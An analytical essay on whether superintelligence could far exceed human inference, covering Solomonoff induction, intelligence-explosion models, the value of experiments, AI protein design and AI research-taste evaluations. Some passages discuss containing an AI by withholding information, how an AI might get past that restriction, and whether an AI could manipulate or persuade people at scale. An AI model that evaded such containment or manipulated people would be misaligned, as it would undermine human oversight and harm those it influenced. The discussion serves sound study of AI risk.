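Brains are physical systems that develop from less than a gigabyte of genetic instructions, so people show that a physical learner can get far more out of 200 million words than current AI systems do. People may still be far from the best possible learners. Nobody has measured a person or an AI system against the ideal reasoner, because no computer can calculate the ideal reasoner's predictions.

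The total surprise of Solomonoff's mixture, the ideal reasoner, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of the predictor's program. Suppose the code that trains one of Kim and colleagues' groups of models takes 100,000 bits. Over 200 million tokens, the ideal reasoner would then average at most 0.0005 bits per token worse than those models. It might do much better, but the theorem doesn't limit how much.

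The same reasoning gives a less definite answer for people, even if a computer could run a human brain. If all 6 billion bits of the genome contribute to learning, the ideal reasoner's disadvantage could be as much as 29 bits per word over 210 million words. Picking a word blindly from a dictionary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits, so this limit doesn't guarantee that the ideal reasoner would do better than blind guessing. If only the 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins matters, the disadvantage is at most about 0.6 bits per word. An ideal reasoner without our inherited biases might therefore learn less from a childhood's worth of words than a child does.

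## Does the ideal reasoner show that minds far beyond ours are possible?

Someone can accept all the mathematics of ideal inference and still doubt that a machine will ever infer much more from data than a clever person does. Yudkowsky thinks that one could. Written out in steps, the argument behind *That Alien Message* is roughly this:

1. The limit on what anyone can infer from data lies far above what people infer.
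2. Physical machines could come much closer to that limit than people do.
3. Doing so would bring large advantages in science, strategy and understanding people.
4. A superintelligence could therefore know far more than its evidence seems to us to support, and giving it little information would be weak protection.

The theory of ideal inference is directly relevant only to step 1, and it defines the limit without showing how far above us that limit is. We need other evidence to determine what engineers can build and how valuable better inference would be.

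### How far above people is the limit?

How far people fall short of an ideal reasoner depends on the task. AI Impacts' online survey *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so they have almost no room to improve. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so the ceiling on planning is low for everyone. Chess has a high ceiling, and computers have played it better than the best people since 1997.

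Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest chess rating that any person has reached as 2,882 and puts the best programs above 3,600. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 718 points weaker can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 1.6%

of the available points, or fewer than two in a hundred games. That is nearly as one-sided as a match between a beginner, at about 1,000, and a strong club player, at 1,800. The comparison is approximate, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other. It also says little about inference from data, because chess programs beat people by computing better, not by extracting more from scarce evidence.

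Some people think we are already close to the limit on inference. The blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in March 2026 that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which at some point hardly changes the ball, and he estimates that smart people aren't quite at the bound. The blog also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think chance affects elections so much that AI won't forecast them meaningfully better than trained people do, especially those who work in teams.

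Neither Chollet nor anyone else has measured how close human reasoning is to ideal, and the theorems about Solomonoff induction don't tell us. The elliptic-curve seeds and the retinal photographs are some evidence against his view, but the AI systems in those cases succeeded through a quick search or a vast number of examples, so neither case shows that people reason badly from the examples they have.

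Yudkowsky's comparison with a supernova rebuts the assumption that a limit must be close because it exists. But Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason why the limit is close for a particular task, and the comparison doesn't address that reason. Step 1 is therefore true of some tasks and false of others, and we can't work out from the ideal alone which are more common among the tasks that matter.

### Could a machine come closer than we do?

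We know of no reason why human brains should be near the limit of intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and a brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal. A commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* reports a common view that returns to larger or better brains diminish because of the body's competing needs, which probably wouldn't apply to machines. This is a good reason to expect that smarter minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much smarter, and machines have their own constraints, such as the cost of chips and electricity.

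Differences between people also suggest that small changes can matter. DragonGod's *Why do people think humans are stupid* questions the belief that human intelligence is far below the limit of what is possible. One reader replied that a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder would have no idea what was going on, although the two had similar brains. The reader concedes that this example is more about knowledge than intelligence, so it better supports an argument about what a system knows than one about how well it infers.

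*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the range of human IQs, about 90 points, corresponds to a roughly hundredfold difference in effective training compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. Each tenfold increase would therefore add about 45 points. An IQ of 3,000, a figure that some people on LessWrong have used, would require about 64 tenfold increases, which the post suggests may be impossible even for a civilisation that used all the energy of a star.

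Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. Under the same rule, ten years of growth at that rate would add 450 IQ points. IQ tests rank people against each other, so a score of 550 has no meaning, and the growth may slow. But the calculation shows that sharply diminishing returns alone wouldn't keep AI near the human range if computing power kept growing exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single scale of intelligence, because AI systems are superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others.

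Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, use the ideal agent as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, but defining an endpoint doesn't show how to reach it. Similarly, in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum share of heat that any engine can turn into work, but his result didn't show how close to that maximum a real engine would get. Solomonoff's ideal is harder to approach because no program can compute it. Li and Teng also proved that a predictor can be almost ideal on average and still fail badly in a particular world.

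Some people expect AI to close the gap by designing its own successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common model of this process, in which a system's capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k and r are constants. If r is greater than one, capability becomes infinite on a definite date. For example, if r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. Ord points out that this can't happen if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, such as a month, because only a limited number of rounds fit in before any date. He expects real growth to depart from the curve before then in any case, perhaps because it nears a conceptual or practical limit. Capability might still rise by many orders of magnitude first. The equation doesn't determine where it would level off,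 and neither does the theory of ideal inference.

### What would better inference be worth?

The LessWrong argument about decoding raw webcam frames began in 2022 with a post by someone who had once accepted Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence and now found it close to magical thinking. The author mainly objected that further improvements in prediction soon add little value. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays out $1,000,000, and a customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. The insurer can make the following profits by identifying customers who are unlikely to claim:

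| Confidence that the customer won't claim | Expected profit | Gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | – |
| 99% | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | $900 |

Each improvement cuts the error tenfold but is worth only a tenth as much as the one before.

The arithmetic is right, but several readers thought it described the wrong kind of progress. They argued that a much smarter insurer would look for questions it used to answer no better than chance and could now answer with 99% confidence, rather than try to earn a few more dollars from the same policy, and that there are far more such questions. The author replied that this assumes better prediction in one field carries over to others, and asked for evidence that it does.

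Another reader noted that very high accuracy matters when a mistake is fatal and the risk comes up repeatedly. With a 99% chance of surviving each of 100 trials, the chance of surviving them all is 37%. With 99.99%, it is 99%. The author answered that a few such jumps don't show that the returns continue. For a fixed number of trials they don't, since raising the chance per trial further, to 99.9999%, would add only about one percentage point.

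The returns to accuracy look different if it makes longer plans possible. If one mistake ruins a plan and nobody can correct it, a planner who gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. That rises to 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%, so each tenfold reduction in error allows plans ten times as long. How much this helps depends on whether long plans can work at all in an unpredictable world.

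In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that a sophisticated forecast beats a simple one by a wide margin in the short term, but that the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer, whose work others can test, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to test. They think the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI assistants for short-term tasks. For example, they doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

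Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on cognitive tests that the army gave to recruits.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

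Barak and Edelman infer that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs that involve long-term decisions. If it were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But among the chief executives, scores and pay both rise with the size of the company, and decisions in a large company affect more people and probably reach further ahead. AI Impacts adds that companies may also select for other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain why leaders' average scores fall below the top 0.1% even if intelligence were very useful to them. All these averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, so they are poor evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

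AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits in a chaotic system, but does not accept that the benefits disappear, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. It thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong to conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. One of Barak and Edelman's readers objected that science often needs long-term plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

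AI has carried out larger projects since 2022. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Programmers can test a translated program as it grows, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at work of that kind, so their claim about strategy remains open.

Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant scenarios. AI Impacts describes stories in which an AI makes a single remark that changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends in disaster exactly as the AI planned. No intelligence could predict such a chain, though AI Impacts notes that few people's concerns about AI depend on it. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post made the related point that opponents who keep watching and responding can undo the effects of a clever intervention with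 much less intelligence than it took to devise. That favours whoever can observe and act more often, which might well be the AI.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive. An AI might test different approaches on a simulation of a person, but chaos in nerve cells typically magnifies small errors in less than a second, so the simulation would soon behave differently from the person. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and remark that being more intelligent helps little when trying to talk a child out of a toy. Another of Heninger and Johnson's commenters replied that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time. This reply is convincing up to a point, because an advertiser can raise sales without knowing what any particular customer will do. Chaos prevents an AI from controlling exactly what someone does, but it puts no known limit on how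 often an AI could change people's minds.

### Room above us without omniscience

Heninger and Johnson wanted to question whether there is "ample headroom" above human intelligence, but in their title they claim only that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. One commenter agreed with the title but still thought there was ample headroom. He imagined an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do, each thinking 100 times faster than normal and able to control robot bodies. In one year it would do as much thinking as today's 8 billion people could in about 125,000 years. It still couldn't predict the weather a year ahead, and it might infer no more from a photograph than one clever person does, but it would far exceed humanity in most respects.

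Heninger and Johnson themselves say there is undoubtedly ample room to outperform humans at many tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how important the other tasks are. *From AGI to ASI* similarly describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people but not omnipotent, and says it might not be able to cure ageing or upload human brains. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated because extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world. Even if that is right, a system could have a decisive advantage over people without being all-powerful.

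Arguments from speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge don't require any claim about ideal inference. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power grew tenfold a year for ten years, then each copy of an AI that can run today could be replaced by more copies than there are people. Ord notes that many models of an intelligence explosion describe only this kind of growth, which he calls a labour explosion. They multiply the available computing power by the efficiency of the software to get the amount of AI labour, so doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers without making any of them smarter.

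Noahpinion gives an example of what breadth might achieve. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of many small techniques spread across the workforce. An AI that received recordings and sensor readings from the whole factory could combine these techniques even if it reasoned no better than the employees, though it would have to test its ideas for improving them.

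A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* goes further, arguing that anyone who cannot name a human ability that AI can never match must accept that AI could become enormously powerful by combining all human abilities. A sceptic asked whether very smart people ever acquire several extraordinary abilities at once. People have only one lifetime to practise, so their failure to acquire several is weak evidence about machines. But the commenter's argument has a gap, because AI systems might between them match every human ability without any one system having them all.

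### Would giving an AI little information protect us?

In the story *That Alien Message*, the aliens' thinkers reassure themselves that there is a limit to how much anyone can extract from sensory data, and they never realise how much the humans have worked out. The story can't show that a real AI would do as well as the humans, but people do tend to make the aliens' mistake of judging what others could infer by what they could infer themselves.

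How well such a restriction works depends on what the system already knows. A model trained on a large share of human writing has a general understanding of physics, computers and people, and limiting what it sees afterwards doesn't remove that. The restriction can hide only particular facts, and it does so reliably only if nothing the system receives contains evidence of them.

People are poor judges of which facts have left a trace in data, as the retinal photographs showed. Withholding information from an AI therefore reduces what it can find out by an amount nobody can calculate, and it would be unwise to rely on this protection alone. This holds even if no mind can come close to the ideal, because existing AI systems already find traces that people miss.

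## Would a superintelligence still need experiments and new data?

A reasoner may need a very large number of existing records to answer a question, however cleverly it studies them. Suppose an alarm sounds when the pressure in a tank passes a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1,000,000 pascals, and an engineer wants to find that threshold to within one pascal. If she can set the pressure herself, she can start at 500,000 and halve the remaining range with each test. Twenty tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

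If she only has a log of how the alarm behaved at random pressures, she must rely on the two readings closest to the threshold, one on each side. With n readings, the gap between them averages about 2/n of the range, so she needs about two million readings to narrow it to a millionth of the range. Each test at a pressure she chooses provides one bit, while the millionth random reading provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit on average, because it almost always falls outside the gap. Choosing helps far less when each test can rule out only one possibility, as with the combinations of a lock.

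The engineer's 20 tests also have to happen one after another, since the pressure in each test depends on the previous result. If she had k identical alarms, she could run k tests at the same time and divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts. This takes fewer rounds but more tests.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
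| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

If every round took a month, 99 alarms would save her 17 months.

### Expected information gain

Most experiments don't have an obvious halfway point. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general rule, which is to choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain. This is the mutual information between X, which hypothesis is true, and Y, the result of the experiment:

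expected gain = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew which hypothesis was true. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases. A test that is positive for exactly one of them has an expected information gain of 0.81 bits, and a test that is positive for exactly two has an expected gain of 1 bit. A test that is positive half the time regardless of the disease is as unpredictable as the second test, but its expected gain is zero.

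A doctor would also consider cost, and might prefer the first test if it were half the price. The calculation covers only the diseases on the doctor's list, so if the patient has one that isn't on it, the test with the largest calculated gain may be useless.

Some hypotheses predict the same observations until somebody intervenes. In the earlier example of walking and sleep, surveying another person has an expected information gain of zero. If the two directions of causation start out equally likely, persuading one person to walk every day and seeing how they sleep has an expected gain of about 0.07 bits. A superintelligence that studied only the survey would never get that information, unless it already knew something else about sleep.

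### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects such a system to face limits that more intelligence can't remove. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data needed to answer a question don't exist. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would be drastically better at choosing between them, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

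Amodei predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' progress in a single year. Faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough. If biologists spend half of each project thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would still need 50.5% of the original time. Most of the tenfold speedup therefore has to come from choosing better experiments, inventing better instruments and running many projects at once.

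Amodei thinks these gains are available because a small number of discoveries drive most of biology, and people often make them later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is fair evidence that existing knowledge contains useful ideas nobody has noticed. But we pick examples like this in hindsight because the ideas worked, and researchers needed experiments to find out that this one did.

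### Do the known laws already settle the answers?

The LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes Amodei saying in an interview that, for some problems in biology, "you just have to try things". One reader replied that if our best model of physics fits on a postcard, it isn't clear why anyone would, in principle, need an experiment. On this view, once experiments have established the laws of physics, further experiments mainly save computation.

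In chemistry, experiments can save an enormous amount of computation. The exact calculation for a molecule must assign a number to every possible arrangement of its electrons. Even in a crude version, with only twice as many available states as electrons, water's 10 electrons have 184,756 arrangements and caffeine's 102 have about 10⁶⁰, which is ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. No physical machine could do this calculation directly, but a chemist can measure caffeine's melting point in minutes.

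Chemists have approximations that take far less computation and are often good enough, and a superintelligence would probably find better ones. But some questions need very accurate answers. How tightly two molecules bind depends exponentially on the energy involved, so at room temperature an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, less than 2% of the energy of a typical bond between two carbon atoms, changes the predicted strength tenfold. Anyone without an approximation they can trust to this accuracy has to measure the strength instead.

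Biology has a further problem that unlimited computing power wouldn't solve. Another reader pointed out that the laws of physics describe how things change but not how they start, so a superintelligence would still have to find out what a dog is. The laws allow countless genomes, and which ones exist depends partly on chance. People have already recorded many of the existing ones, but the next patient's tumour will contain mutations that nobody has seen.

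The reader who raised the postcard doubted that even a superintelligence would solve biology by simulating people atom by atom, and agreed that it would have to collect some data. But he still claimed that it would need far fewer experiments than we do, and that the data people need are a poor guide to what it would need. The example of the engineer's alarm supports him, since 20 well-chosen tests replace two million random readings. However, this reduction depends on being able to choose the tests, and some tests are slow.

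*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Amodei hopes that a reliable biological marker of ageing would allow much shorter trials. Someone would first have to check that the marker predicts how long people live, though old blood samples from people whose later lives are on record might speed that up.

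### Eleven proteins in a hundred

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, each meant to bind to one of five target proteins. GPT-6.2 received the structure of each target and the place where the new protein should bind, and wrote code that generated suitable shapes. A specialised model then proposed chains of amino acids that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped to choose which proteins to make.

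OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that successes per target ranged from one for TrkA to 18 for an immune protein called IL-17A. If all the candidates seemed equally promising beforehand, each test provided, on average, about half a bit of information that the design process had not.

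At this success rate, a laboratory has to make 26 designs to have a 95% chance that at least one binds. In the early days of the field, researchers screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that bound, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026) in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. In that study, two Claude models chose and ran open-source design programs without human help on any design decision. Of their 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound. At that rate, a laboratory would need to make 10 designs for the same 95% chance.

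The two rates don't show which company's model is better, because the targets and methods differed. Selecting designs more strictly before testing also raises the rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher rates than OpenAI's own. An average rate can also mislead about the next target. Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets but none for the other, a protein called MBP.

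As designs improve, each test provides more information until half the designs work, and less after that. The designs that Claude ranked first for each target bound 49% of the time, so testing one provides almost a full bit of information, about twice as much as testing one of OpenAI's candidates.

Earlier experiments made much of this saving possible, because the specialised models learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Some scientists also suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. As evidence against this, OpenAI cites two sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for the same new shape. They differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

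Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. A protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. Researchers would still have to measure what else the protein binds to, how stable it is and how it affects the body. Those results depend on far more than the structure of one target, so they should be harder to predict.

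### Could a lack of data slow an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion, in which AI designs its own successors, would depend on AI systems learning to do AI research. This research happens mostly on computers, where experiments are much faster than in biology, but people disagree about whether AI systems would have the data to learn it.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in a Transformer article that better sample efficiency can't make up for data that doesn't exist yet. AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making the chips for them. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run.

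His example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Even if all its employees wore cameras, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions, he expects it would take months to record enough to begin. The first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks these delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, reports a similar shortage today. His tasks require experts in attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited.

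Reed is least convincing when he dismisses sample efficiency. New engineers at TSMC learn their jobs by watching colleagues and asking questions, without a library of recordings. A machine that learned as efficiently could do the same, and could share what it learned with every copy of itself. An intelligence explosion confined to software also wouldn't have to wait for the AI to learn how to make chips. Reed's argument is much stronger for things that nobody knows yet, such as how to run a company successfully for decades.

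*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the AI research organisation Forethought, relies on this kind of machine. It predicts that AI systems doing research inside a data centre will invent a far more sample-efficient learning method. The method that trained AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go, and the transformer works on images and sound as well as text. A learning method developed on digital tasks would therefore probably work on most jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

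Forethought accepts that problems with data would slow the intelligence explosion in two ways. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles and programs people have written about it, but none would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. Training data would also become harder to improve once it was better than anything human experts could produce. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

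It argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each takes 50% longer, the total is 36 months, but the steps still get shorter. The conclusion changes if each step needs a fixed minimum time, as Ord suggested it might. If every improvement also required two months of collecting new data from the outside world, progress would settle at a steady pace. Forethought replies that AI researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, which is plausible for experiments on learning methods but not for Reed's chip factory.

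The main uncertainty in Forethought's case, which Forethought acknowledges, is whether training a model from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as human learning. The case also relies partly on other routes, such as artificial data and models that learn more from the information in their context. People show that such efficiency is possible, but we don't know how soon machines will reach it, and the savings so far are small compared with the gap between the amounts of data that models and people learn from.

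Forethought also concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can take over AI research. Reed's objection is mostly about the period before that point, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A lack of data could delay the start of an intelligence explosion by years without stopping it once it had begun.

### How well does AI choose experiments?

Reed thinks AI lacks the data to learn certain skills, including deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The models and people being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote the code for all of them and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing.

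Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, so it could reach in about 17 hours of computing time a result that took the expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

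With so few problems, the figure of 2.3 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems also suited AI, because each came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. The test didn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving, or large projects that run many experiments at once.

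The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

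More thought probably saves some experiments, but in two other tests it came nowhere near replacing them. A good forecaster can skip an experiment whose result is predictable, because it would expect to learn little from running it. When models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the lowest error that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn also forced Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

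The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments for robots to carry out in a physical laboratory. The system produced a test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best method that researchers had published in August 2025. Nobody gave human scientists the same robots and number of experiments, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 chooses experiments better than they do.

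Finding a new question may be harder than testing a known one. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent research paper and proposed small follow-up experiments. Most proposals were sound, but they usually checked the paper's own claims or extended them in ways many researchers would have suggested, and few opened a new direction. The study had no human comparison, so people given the same papers might not have done any better.
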